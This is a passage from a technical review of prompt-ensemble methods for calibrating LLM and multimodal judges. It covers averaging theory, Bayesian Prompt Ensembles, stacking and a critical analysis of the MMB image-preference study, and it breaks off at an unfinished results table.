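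Disagreement between people also limits how narrow the intervals can be. Sheng and colleagues built plain conformal intervals around one randomly chosen annotator's score to predict the average of three. For the relevance of summaries, these intervals had a width of 2.00, compared with 2.08 for intervals built around GPT-4o mini's scores. For coherence, the widths were 2.00 and 2.65. The comparison favours people slightly, since the annotator's own score is part of the average. Even so, it suggests that some of the intervals in the multimodal study are wide because people disagree on the scores.

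The intervals predict the annotators' scores, including any mistakes and prejudices in them. If the annotators marked down a certain style of image, the intervals for that style would be too low, but the measured coverage would still be 90%. The American and Chinese annotators in the study of food, fashion and architecture would have needed different intervals for the same pictures, and the guarantee for each set would have applied only to the group that supplied the labels.

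## Theory: why averaging over prompts can help, and how Bayesian weights are set

A prompt ensemble can remove error that changes with the wording of the prompt, but not error shared by all the wordings. Suppose a judge scores one answer under three wordings of the same instruction and returns 3, 4 and 5, while the human score is 2. The average, 4, is still two points too high because the judge overrated the answer under every wording. If the scores had been 1, 2 and 3, the average would have matched the human score.

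### The error that averaging removes

For squared error the split is exact. Let $s_k$ be the score under wording $k$, $K$ the number of wordings, $\bar{s}$ the average score and $y$ the human score. Then

$$(\bar{s} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k - \bar{s})^2.$$

The squared error of the averaged score equals the mean squared error of the scores from the individual prompt wordings minus the variance of those scores. For example, if the scores are 3, 4 and 5 and their average is 2 points from the correct score, the squared error of the average is 4.67 − 0.67 = 4. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace this identity to a 1994 result by Krogh and Vedelsby. They warn that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and a plain average.

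The same reasoning shows how much each extra wording is worth. If a developer draws $K$ wordings at random from a large pool, the expected squared error on an item is

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{K},$$

where $b$ is the gap between the pool's average score and the human score, and $v$ is the variance of the scores across the pool. If the shared gap and the standard deviation are both one point, a single wording has an expected squared error of 2. Five wordings reduce it to 1.2 and twenty to 1.05, but no number of wordings can bring it below 1. The gap $b$ need not be a score bias, since it may be +1 on one item and −1 on the next.

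Text-only judges show these diminishing returns. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports the accuracy of three judges of different sizes when up to eight scores are combined. The largest judge's accuracy rose from 71.7% with one score to 77.3% with two and 81.5% with eight, but the eighth score added only 0.1 points. The smallest judge gained more, rising from 52.3% to 71.4%, which is about the largest judge's accuracy with one score. Adding a reference example to the prompt raised the largest judge's accuracy by one or two points with one score, but changed it by at most half a point with eight. The example seems to have reduced much the same variation that averaging removes.

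The identity allows wordings that disagree more to make the ensemble worse. If three wordings all give the correct score of 4, the error and the spread are both zero. If a bad wording that gives a 1 replaces one of them, the spread rises to 2, but the mean squared error of the single wordings rises to 3, so the ensemble's squared error rises from 0 to 1. Wood and colleagues therefore argue against maximising disagreement for its own sake.

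### Averaging probabilities

A similar rule applies to pairwise comparisons. Suppose two wordings give the human favourite in the bicycle example probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3.

| | First wording | Second wording | Mean of the two | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the human choice | 0.9 | 0.3 | | 0.6 |
| NLL | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Brier score | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

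The averaged probability does better than the two wordings do on average, though worse than the better wording. This happens because both measures are convex functions of the probability, meaning that their graphs bend upwards. For a convex function, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. If $p_k$ is the probability that wording $k$ gives to the human choice, then

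$$-\log\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\, p_k\Bigr) \;\le\; \sum_k w_k\,(-\log p_k)$$

for any weights $w_k$ that are not negative and add up to 1. The Brier score obeys the same inequality. Since this is true for every pair of images, it is also true of the average over a test set. With equal weights, an ensemble is never worse on these measures than the average single wording.

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove that adding members to an ensemble never worsens the expected value of a convex measure if the members are interchangeable, as randomly drawn prompt wordings are.

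Accuracy isn't convex, so combining more wordings can lower it. Suppose 60% of the wordings in a large pool pick the right image for a certain pair. A majority vote of three random wordings is then right 64.8% of the time, and a very large vote is almost always right. If only 40% of the wordings pick the right image, a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a very large vote is almost always wrong. Whether voting raises overall accuracy depends on how many pairs of each kind there are. Mattei and Garreau demonstrate this with a neural network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions. As they combined more versions of the network, the NLL fell steadily, but overall accuracy followed no clear pattern. Accuracy rose on images that the full ensemble classified correctly and fell on the others.

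The convexity argument also does not guarantee a lower ECE. Averaging either lowers a judge's average confidence or leaves it unchanged. In the table, the two wordings give opposite verdicts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and the ensemble's confidence is 0.6. Lower confidence helps an overconfident judge, as most of the judges described so far are, but it can make a judge underconfident if its confidence was already right, or more underconfident if it was already too low.

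More votes may not keep improving calibration either. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that ECE was lowest with about ten repeated samples for most of its text-only judges, and that the models tended to become overconfident with more samples. This is surprising if confidence is the majority's share of the votes. That share cannot rise on average as samples are added, so overconfidence could grow only if accuracy fell.

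All these guarantees compare the ensemble with an average wording, which is a weak standard when wordings differ as much as those Slyman and colleagues tried with GPT-4o. An ensemble that weights good and bad wordings equally may do worse than the best wording alone, so it makes sense to use the labels to set the weights.

### Deriving the Bayesian weights

*Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of the same name (BPE) for text classification. BPE treats the prompt wording as a hidden variable. It assumes that one of the $K$ wordings, $a_1, \dots, a_K$, is the right one to use, and that the labelled sample is evidence of which one it is.

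Let the labelled sample $D$ contain $n$ cases, where $x_j$ is the input and $y_j$ the human label. Before seeing any labels, every wording has the same probability, $1/K$. Each wording's log-likelihood measures how well it predicts the labels:

$$\ell_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x_j, a_k).$$

This is the wording's NLL on the sample with the sign reversed, added up instead of averaged. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each wording after the labels are known, called the posterior:

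$$p(a_k \mid D) = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\ell_i}}.$$

BPE arrives at its weights by variational inference, which turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. It looks for the weights that maximise

$$F(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \ell_k \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log w_k.$$

The sum containing $\ell_k$ is largest when all the weight is on the wording that predicts the labels best. The other term is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are equal. Up to a constant, $F(w)$ is a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole labelled sample, by the same inequality as before.

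To solve the problem, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the weights sum to 1 and set the derivative for each weight to zero:

$$\ell_k - \log w_k - 1 + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\ell_i}}.$$

This is exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. Variational inference is normally an approximation for cases where the posterior is too hard to compute, but with a fixed list of wordings there is nothing to approximate, and a spreadsheet is enough to find the weights. For a new case $x$, the prediction is the weighted average

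$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y \mid x, a_k).$$

Suppose three wordings have mean log-likelihoods of −0.45, −0.50 and −0.70 per label. Their typical probabilities for the human choice are then 0.64, 0.61 and 0.50, so the third wording is about as informative as a coin toss. If the means stay the same as the sample grows, the weights change as follows.

| Labels | Wording at −0.45 | Wording at −0.50 | Wording at −0.70 |
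|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BPE spreads its weight across the wordings when it has five labels, but with 50 it puts almost all the weight on one, even though the runner-up is nearly as good. This happens because the log-likelihoods grow in proportion to the number of labels, while the entropy cannot exceed $\log K$, which is 1.10 for three wordings.

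### Why the weights settle on one wording

*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) explains this behaviour. Bayesian averaging, which Minka calls "soft model selection", assumes that exactly one candidate produced all the data. The weights reflect only uncertainty about which one did. More data removes that uncertainty, so if two candidates have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the second eventually gets all the weight.

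His example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle alone is an imperfect classifier, but an equal vote of the three is always right. Bayesian averaging gives more weight to the best-fitting circle as the training set grows, so its accuracy falls. The same could happen with a judge if one wording stressed colour, another anatomy and another composition, and people preferred whichever picture won on at least two of these qualities. An equal vote would match every human choice, but with enough labels BPE would keep only one wording.

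The weights can also become lopsided by chance. Suppose two wordings are equally good in the long run, and the difference between their log-likelihoods on a single label has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 50 labels, the total difference has a standard deviation of 3.5, and in about half of such samples one wording would get a weight above 0.9. Bayes' rule is much less prone to this if one of the wordings really produced the labels, because the labels would then be ten times as likely under the other wording at most one time in ten. That assumption is false for every wording, since people don't produce their preferences by running a judge's prompt.

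Stacking starts from a different question, namely which mixture of the candidates predicts best. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend it for situations where none of the candidates is the true source of the data. Applied to prompts, it chooses the weights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_j \mid x_j, a_k).$$

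Stacking mixes the probabilities from different wordings before taking the logarithm, whereas BPE computes a log-likelihood for each wording separately and then weights them. BPE therefore can't give extra weight to a pair of wordings because each is right where the other is wrong.

Suppose a labelled sample has equal numbers of photographs and drawings, and two wordings give the human choice these probabilities:

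| | Photographs | Drawings | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.857 |
| Wording B | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.883 |
| Equal mixture | 0.545 | 0.55 | 0.602 |

With 200 labels, BPE gives prompt A a weight of 0.994, even though A is right only on the photographs. Stacking gives A a weight of 0.51 at any sample size, and the resulting mixture always picks the option humans prefer, though with little confidence.

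When the candidates are models fitted to the same data, stacking has to leave out each case in turn and predict it from the rest, because otherwise it would favour models that had merely memorised the data. Fixed wordings avoid this step, since the judge's probabilities don't depend on the labelled sample. (They do if the prompt includes labelled cases as examples.)

For such wordings, BPE's formula is the same as the one Yao and colleagues call pseudo-Bayesian model averaging (pseudo-BMA). They also tested a version that allows for chance differences in the sample. It gives the labelled cases random weights, computes the candidates' weights, and averages the results over many rounds. Two equally good wordings would each get the higher weight in some rounds, so their averaged weights would be more similar. This version did better than plain pseudo-BMA but not as well as stacking. A developer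 with an existing BPE implementation could add the random reweighting in a few lines of code.

Stacking can overfit small samples. With 100 wordings and 20 labels, it has 99 weights to set and can easily produce a mixture that fits those 20 labels by accident. BPE starts from equal weights and moves away from them gradually, so it is a reasonable choice for a handful of labels. As the sample grows, the case for stacking gets stronger, while BPE moves toward selecting a single wording. Selection is still fine if one wording is better than any mixture.

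Near-duplicate prompts can also distort Bayesian weights. Yao (2019) points out in *Bayesian Aggregation* that stacking is immune to duplicate candidates, whereas Bayesian averaging can fail badly when the list contains many similar weak ones. In the earlier example with five labels, suppose the developer's list contains 20 close paraphrases of the weakest wording instead of one. Together they get 76% of the weight, up from 14%. Equal weighting would give them 91%. Prompt lists can easily contain such near-duplicates, because a language model asked for 20 paraphrases will often return several that are almost the same.

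### Results from text-only models

Tonolini and colleagues first tested BPE on several text classification benchmarks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They found that its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the methods they compared it with. They interpret the ensemble as approximating a Bayesian version of the model's input layer, where the model's internal parameters stay fixed and all the uncertainty enters through the instruction. The next section covers the results on images from Slyman and colleagues, who also extended the method to let the weights depend on the image.

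Text classification is a favourable test for the method because the categories usually have fairly clear definitions. When the task is to judge which picture people prefer, much of the remaining error may come from disagreement among people, which rewording the prompt cannot remove.

Equal-weight ensembles predate BPE. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles* (CAPE), Jiang, Ruan and colleagues paraphrased the prompt template and changed the order of the answer options. They report much better calibration for models trained to follow instructions. Reordering also averages out some position bias, which paraphrasing alone would leave in place. CAPE needs no labels, but it can't discount a bad wording as BPE can with a labelled sample.

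Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, offer a theory of why rewording reveals a model's confidence. Suppose that, on average over the rewordings of a question, the model's raw score for answer A is $z$ points higher than for answer B, and that each rewording shifts this difference by random noise. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, the share of rewordings that produce A is

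$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

which is the same as the probability that the model would give to A's token. Someone who can't see the token probabilities could then recover them by rewording the question and counting the answers. This is useful for the many current models that no longer return them.

Recovering a model's probability does not make that probability calibrated, though. If the token probability is 0.9 but the answer is right only 70% of the time, the rewordings will reproduce the same overconfidence. They help with calibration only if the noise is stronger than the theory assumes. If the noise has a scale of 2 instead of 1, for example, a model with a score difference of 2.2 points picks A in 75% of rewordings instead of 90%. The improvement depends on how much the rewordings disturb the model, and nothing ensures that this is the right amount.

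The experiments used three small open models and three sets of multiple-choice science questions, usually with ten rewordings per question. Rewording gave a much lower ECE than assuming that every answer was certainly correct, but that baseline is easy to beat. Yang and colleagues also compared rewording with the model's own token probabilities. Rewording had a lower ECE in eight of nine comparisons but a worse Brier score in seven, mainly because accuracy fell. On one set, Mistral-7B got 74% of the original questions right and 60% after rewriting them to be more verbose.

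This is consistent with the convexity argument, which compares an ensemble with its own members. The original question was not a member, and it was evidently better than most of the rewordings. A developer who mixes a carefully tested prompt with untested paraphrases can lose accuracy in the same way.

Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Bayes*, remove the restriction to a fixed list of wordings and search for prompts as well as weighting them. The user describes in words what a good prompt should contain, and this description serves as the prior. The search then repeats three steps:

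1. A language model proposes a revised version of the current prompt.
2. The algorithm compares how well the two versions fit the labelled data and the prior, allowing for how likely the language model was to propose each from the other.
3. It always accepts the revision if this comparison favours it and otherwise accepts it with a probability that depends on how much worse it is.

If it runs for long enough, such a search visits each prompt in proportion to its posterior probability. It is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from distributions that are too complex to write down. The researchers used several approximations to keep the computation manageable, including estimating the fit from small batches of data. They also let the user sharpen the posterior, which favours the best prompts more strongly than Bayes' rule does.

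The tests involved answering questions rather than judging, and confidence was the share of ten answers that agreed. AIME is a mathematics competition, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and QASPER has questions about research papers. All figures are percentages.

| Method | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | QASPER accuracy | QASPER ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
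| One fixed prompt | 9.0 | 31.5 | 47.8 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 26.2 |
| Reworded questions | 12.6 | 21.1 | 43.7 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Reworded system prompts | 7.2 | 19.7 | 47.3 | 18.4 | 59.7 | 23.9 |
| One optimised prompt | 11.9 | 27.4 | 46.6 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 21.6 |
| Textual Bayes | 15.0 | 22.0 | 48.6 | 15.4 | 60.9 | 17.7 |

(For SimpleQA and QASPER, the ECE is a variant that groups answers with the same meaning.)

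Rewording the system prompt, which holds the general instructions, is the closest of these methods to an equal-weight prompt ensemble. It lowered the ECE a great deal on AIME, slightly on QASPER and not at all on SimpleQA. Textual Bayes did better on the last two, partly because it found better prompts. Comparing it with a single optimised prompt partly separates the effect of better prompts from that of using several, and suggests that using several lowered the ECE by a further two to five points. The samples were small, with 30 questions from AIME and 100 from each of the other sets.

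### Whether the assumptions hold for judges

The BPE paper describes its prompts as different but semantically equivalent. Rewording a prompt can easily break that equivalence. Yang and colleagues suspect that some of their rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question, and one of their examples shows a milder change. The original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The verbose version asks which organ or region begins the process "through enzyme secretion", which points toward the two wrong options that mention enzymes and away from saliva, the right answer.

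Judging instructions have the same problem. An instruction that lists sharpness and lighting sets different criteria for the two bicycle pictures than one that stresses the caption. A judge that prefers the green door under one instruction and the blue door under the other may be certain both times. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this in a text-only setting by having human experts check each paraphrased template several times, so that disagreement between templates reflects the judge's uncertainty rather than a change in the criteria.

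A weighted average can still predict well when the prompts aren't equivalent, because neither the convexity argument nor stacking requires equivalence. Yao notes that averaging is more likely to help when the candidates are dissimilar and do well on different parts of the data. The developer therefore has to decide what the ensemble is for. Including wordings with different criteria makes sense for predicting human preferences, but not for measuring how unsure the judge is about one fixed question.

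BPE also assumes that the same weights suit every image. In the example with photographs and drawings, the best fixed mixture has an NLL of 0.602. Using wording A for photographs and wording B for drawings would lower it to 0.105, since the human choice would always get a probability of 0.9. A method called hierarchical stacking lets the weights vary with the input. Fitting them separately for each kind of input would leave few labels per kind and make the weights erratic, so the method pulls each set of weights towards a common average, more strongly when the kinds seem to behave alike. Yao describes ordinary stacking as the special case in which all kinds share the same weights.

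Researchers often go further and read disagreement between wordings as a measure of what the model does not know. The calculation itself is sound. Let $H$ be the entropy of a probability distribution, which is highest when the judge gives both images the same probability. The uncertainty of an equal-weight ensemble then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) \;+\; \text{disagreement between wordings}.$$

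If two wordings both give the first image a probability of 0.5, the ensemble's entropy is 0.69, and none of it comes from disagreement between the wordings. If they give 0.95 and 0.05, the average and the entropy are the same, but 0.49 of the entropy comes from disagreement. The usual interpretation is that the images are a close call in the first case and that the model lacks knowledge in the second.

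That interpretation is doubtful for judges. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers across paraphrases improved calibration on question answering, but that models trained with human feedback were particularly sensitive to the prompt. The paper leaves open whether this sensitivity reflects a deeper change in how the models store and retrieve knowledge or is only a superficial effect of the training. If it is superficial, two models with the same knowledge could differ greatly in how much their answers vary across prompts.

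Agreement between wordings doesn't show that the judge knows the answer either. A judge that never checks the colour of the door may prefer the better-lit picture under every wording, with high confidence each time. The ensemble would then report almost no uncertainty about a wrong verdict. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* measures disagreement on a set of cases with known answers and ranks each new judgment against them, rather than using the raw disagreement directly. This still can't identify unanimous mistakes, because they show as little disagreement as unanimous correct verdicts.

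## Comparative experiment: prompt ensembles on text-to-image preferences

Slyman and colleagues extended BPE by making the weights depend on the kind of image, and called the result Multimodal Mixture-of-Bayesian Prompt Ensembles (MMB). They compared MMB with BPE, a plain average and single prompts on pairs of generated images, which makes their study the most direct test so far of what prompt ensembles add to a multimodal judge.

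### How MMB sets its weights

MMB needs a small labelled sample and a larger set of images without labels. It works in five steps:

1. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, turns each unlabelled image into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar images.
2. A clustering algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into $K$ groups and finds the centre of each.
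3. MMB compares each labelled or new image with every centre and works out how far the image belongs to each group.
4. It uses the labelled sample to learn a separate set of prompt weights for each group.
5. For a new image, it mixes the groups' weights in proportion to the image's membership and uses the mixture to average the judge's probabilities.

The membership in step 3 is a matter of degree. If $s_z(x)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and the centre of group $z$, then

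$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_z(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply MMB separates the groups. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to one of two groups and 0.6 to the other. With $\tau = 1$ its memberships are 0.55 and 0.45, so the groups hardly matter. With $\tau = 0.1$ they are 0.88 and 0.12, and with $\tau = 0.01$ the image belongs almost entirely to the first group. The paper doesn't report the value it used or explain how MMB combines the memberships of the two images in a pair.

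In step 4, MMB looks for the weights $w_{zk}$ (for group $z$ and wording $a_k$) that maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{z=1}^{K} p(z \mid x_j)\Bigl[\sum_{k} w_{zk}\log p(y_j \mid x_j, a_k) \;-\; \sum_{k} w_{zk}\log w_{zk}\Bigr].$$

The bracket has the same two parts as BPE's objective, the log-likelihood and the entropy. The membership in front of the bracket makes a labelled landscape count mostly towards the weights of the group that contains landscapes. The prediction for a new case is then

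$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\sum_{k} w_{zk}\, p(y \mid x, a_k).$$

### Images, labels and prompts

GPT-4o was the judge throughout. The images and labels came from HPSv2, a dataset that Wu, Hao and colleagues built by having people rank images made from the same caption (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023). The 14,400 pairs come from the test set, where each caption has nine images from nine different generators and ten people ranked every set of nine.

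The labelled samples came from the training part of the dataset, which differs from the test part in two ways. Only one person ranked each set of training pictures, so the labels are noisier. The generated training pictures also come from just four of the nine generators, and those four are close in quality. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 62% to 66% of the time when comparing pictures from any two of these four. Agreement was above 80% for many other pairs of generators and reached 93% for one.

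The weights were therefore fitted to harder pairs than the test pairs. A wording that produces high-confidence judgements loses more log-likelihood on harder pairs, so the sample probably favours wordings that produce less confident judgements more than the test pairs would. The unlabelled images also came from the training part, although MMB assumes that they come from the generator under evaluation. A developer who labels images from that generator would have a better matched sample.

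Slyman and colleagues tried 5, 10 or 20 wordings from their pool of 100, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 labels and between 4 and 64 groups. They repeated the experiment with different random choices of labels and images for clustering, for about 52,000 configurations in all. The four baselines were a wording picked at random, the wording with the highest accuracy on the labelled sample, an equal-weight average and BPE.

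### Accuracy and calibration

The paper gives its fullest results for 10 wordings and 20 labels. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the judge's probabilities for one of the two answers rank the pairs where people gave that answer above the rest. Only the order of the pairs matters, so the area doesn't depend on calibration.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | MCE | NLL | Brier score | Precision-recall area |
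|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random single prompt | 66.7% | 0.260 | 0.401 | 1.002 | 0.271 | 0.702 |
| Best single prompt | 81.2% | 0.127 | 0.317 | 0.618 | 0.152 | 0.847 |
| Plain average | 80.4% | 0.142 | 0.250 | 0.473 | 0.151 | 0.844 |
| BPE | 81.0% | 0.114 | 0.285 | 0.547 | 0.147 | 0.848 |
| MMB | 82.0% | 0.091 | 0.189 | 0.430 | 0.135 | 0.845 |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from avoiding a badly worded prompt, since MMB is only 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the best single prompt (about 115 of the 14,400 pairs). MMB's advantage in calibration is much larger, with an ECE 36% lower than the plain average's and 20% lower than BPE's.

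BPE has a lower ECE than the plain average but a higher NLL. Confident mistakes raise the NLL most, so BPE probably makes more of them. This would fit the tendency of Bayesian weights to concentrate on one prompt wording, which leaves the other wordings little weight to offset its mistakes.

With more labels, the best single prompt overtakes MMB at ordering the pairs. At 50 labels, its precision-recall area is 0.853 to 0.855, depending on the number of wordings available, compared with 0.839 to 0.849 for MMB. The single prompt's ECE is still worse, at 0.117 to 0.122 compared with 0.076 to 0.107. A developer who has 50 labels and only needs to rank pairs can therefore use one prompt, making one call per pair instead of ten.

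Adding wordings improved MMB's calibration more than adding labels did. With five labels, going from 5 to 20 wordings lowered the ECE from 0.113 to 0.080. With 10 wordings, going from 5 to 50 labels lowered it only from 0.092 to 0.088.

Accuracy on this dataset has little room to improve. Wu and colleagues report that a single person agrees with the averaged human ranking on 85.0% of pairs. Their scorer, a version of CLIP trained on 645,090 human comparisons, reaches 83.3%, slightly above MMB. It used far more labels than a prompt ensemble needs, but it scores each image in a single pass.

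### Whether the groups explain the gain

Slyman and colleagues attribute the improvement to different wordings suiting different kinds of image. They ran MMB with 64 image groups and 200 labels and looked at which wording got the most weight in several groups. For pastel drawings of fields, that wording casts the judge as a landscape artist, and for bright pictures of galaxies, as a graphic designer. These are selected examples, and 200 labels over 64 groups is about three per group, so a persona could easily get the most weight by chance. The supplement also shows groups in which the wordings have nearly equal weights, and a coherent group in which no wording stood out.

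The number of groups made almost no difference. With 10 wordings and 20 labels, the ECE was 0.090 or 0.091 and the accuracy 81.9% or 82.0% for anything from 4 to 64 groups. In every other setting, the ECE changed by at most 0.002. With only four groups, very different pictures share a group, so if the gain came from matching wordings to images, finer groups should have improved the results, at least with 50 labels.

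The obvious check is to run MMB with one group, which removes the matching altogether. The paper doesn't report such a run because it considers MMB with one group to be the same as BPE. The printed objective doesn't bear this out. In BPE's objective the entropy appears once, however many labels there are. In MMB's it is inside the sum over labelled cases, so it grows as fast as the log-likelihood does. Setting the derivative to zero, as for BPE, gives

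$$w_{zk} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_{j} p(z \mid x_j)\,\log p(y_j \mid x_j, a_k)}{\sum_{j} p(z \mid x_j)}\right).$$

The exponent is the mean log-likelihood per label within the group, whereas BPE uses the total. The three wordings in the earlier example get weights of about 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29 at any sample size, while BPE gives the first wording a weight of 0.92 after 50 labels.

The difference is just as large with the paper's own figures. The best single prompt has an NLL of 0.618, and the random prompt has 1.002. If two wordings had these average NLLs on 20 labels, the printed formula would give the first about 1.5 times the weight of the second, while BPE would give it about 2,200 times the weight.

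This follows from how the paper derives the objective, which is to find a lower bound on the log-probability of each label and sum the bounds. The derivation assumes that the judge picks a wording separately for each case, whereas BPE assumes that one wording accounts for the whole sample. With equal prior weights, MMB's objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the plain average, which helps explain why the solution stays close to equal weights.

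Gentler weights may therefore explain much of the gain. They would still discount a bad wording, since one with an NLL of 3 would get only about 9% of the weight of one with an NLL of 0.6, but they wouldn't put all the weight on the wording that did best on 20 labels. This is an inference from the printed formula, and the results give it some support. With 10 wordings, MMB's precision-recall area stayed at 0.844 or 0.845 as the labels increased from 5 to 50, almost exactly matching the plain average, while the best single prompt rose from 0.818 to 0.854 and BPE from 0.835 to 0.851. If MMB's weights had been converging on the best wordings, its area should have risen too.

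The paper describes the opposite behaviour, in which the weights converge on the best prompt for each group as labels accumulate, and the entropy is "essentially dropped" with 200 labels. That would be true if the entropy were counted once per group. The code may therefore differ from the formula, in which case this explanation of the gain fails. The version that Slyman and colleagues published at the ICCV conference has the same formula.

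Groups can still help when the weights are gentle. In the earlier example with photographs and drawings, the best fixed mixture had an NLL of 0.602. With two clean groups, the printed formula gives the right wording about 82% of the weight in each group, and the NLL falls to about 0.26. The real wordings evidently don't specialise as much as those in the example.

Anyone with the judge's stored probabilities could answer the question without calling GPT-4o again, by running MMB with one group and BPE with each log-likelihood divided by the number of labels. If both matched the full method, the clustering would be unnecessary.

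### The no-preference test

The second experiment measured how confident the judge is when it has no good reason to prefer either image. It used pictures from *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built partly to measure demographic bias. The pictures show people of different ages, races and genders, with a caption that names an occupation or a field of study.

To get labelled pairs for fitting the weights, Slyman and colleagues made a worse copy of each picture by adding blur, noise, extreme contrast or a blocked-out area, and labelled the original as better. They then tested the judge on pairs of undamaged pictures with the same caption. They argue that neither picture should be preferable, so an unbiased judge should have 50% confidence.

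With 10 wordings and 20 labels, the average confidence was 0.839 for a random prompt, 0.831 for the best single prompt, 0.715 for BPE, 0.705 for MMB and 0.656 for the plain average. The paper calls MMB the most balanced method because it had the second-lowest confidence and strong results on HPSv2.

But 50% is not always the right answer. The benchmark's pictures come from an image generator and an existing collection. They were edited to vary the person's appearance, and some edits will have worked better than others. The sample instruction lists blur, warping and poor composition as flaws to look for, so if only one nurse has a distorted hand, the judge should prefer the other picture with high confidence.

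The average is also a very poor measure of demographic bias, because it ignores which person the judge preferred. If a judge gave the man's picture a probability of 0.55 in every pair of a man and a woman, its confidence of 0.55 would look excellent, even though it always favoured men. A judge that reported 0.75 but favoured men and women equally often would do much worse on this test, despite having no bias between the two groups. A judge that chose at random, with a confidence of 0.5 in every pair, would get a perfect result.

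The original benchmark is better designed for this purpose. Chen, Du and colleagues showed the judge one picture at a time, asked how likely the person was to have the occupation, and measured how much the scores varied across demographic groups. For pairwise comparisons, one could use pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's race or gender and count how often the judge picks the picture of each group.

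A simpler explanation for the ensembles' low confidence is that their wordings contradict one another, which pulls the average towards 0.5. That would happen even if the judge had no demographic bias.

### The order of the images

Position bias could produce such contradictions. Some of the 100 instructions reverse the order of the inputs, but Slyman and colleagues don't specify whether this swaps the two images or only moves the caption. If it swaps the images, part of the ensemble's advantage over a single prompt comes from the swapping rather than the rewording. The swapping would also cancel the bias unevenly, because even if half the pool had the images swapped, a random choice of ten instructions would contain five of each kind only about a quarter of the time.

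The published figures suggest that the position of the preferred image was not balanced either. For MMB, the paper reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.627. If each of the two answers had been correct equally often, an accuracy of 82.0% would give a kappa of 0.64. Together with an F1 score of 0.778, which combines precision and recall for one of the answers, this implies that one answer was correct in only about 41% of pairs. The cause may be how the researchers ordered the images or how they coded ties among the ten annotators. Either way, a judge that always gave the other answer would be right about 59% of the time, so a bias toward that answer would raise a judge's accuracy.

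*GenArena* (2026), a system for comparing image generators, includes the missing check by showing the judge every pair in both orders. It records a preference if the judge picks the same image both times and a tie otherwise. Using one wording in both orders would also be a good baseline for a prompt ensemble. It takes only two calls, and if averaging the two probabilities gave most of the ensemble's benefit, there would be little reason to make ten.

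### Recalibrating a single prompt

There seems to be no published replication of MMB, and the original results cover only GPT-4o. A repeat with other judges could use the newer dataset in *HPSv3* (2025), where 9 to 19 people compared each pair. It should include pairs beyond those kept for training, on which agreement exceeded 95%, because contested pairs are needed to test whether a judge becomes less confident where people disagree.

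The experiment also doesn't test a recalibrated single prompt. Recalibration uses the labelled sample to fit a simple function that makes the judge's probabilities more accurate, for instance by lowering them all if the judge is overconfident. It usually leaves the order of the cases unchanged and needs only one call per case. Since the best single prompt with 50 labels already ordered the pairs better than MMB, recalibration alone might have closed the gap in ECE.

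*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) makes this comparison on a related task. Seven open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters labelled content as safe or unsafe under 15 prompt wordings. The researchers did all the fitting on 8,109 labelled images from UnsafeBench. They then tested on new images from UnsafeBench and, without refitting, on HoliSafe-Bench, where the models classify an image together with a question. The table gives averages over the seven models.

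| Method | Calls per case | UnsafeBench NLL | UnsafeBench ECE | HoliSafe-Bench NLL | HoliSafe-Bench ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
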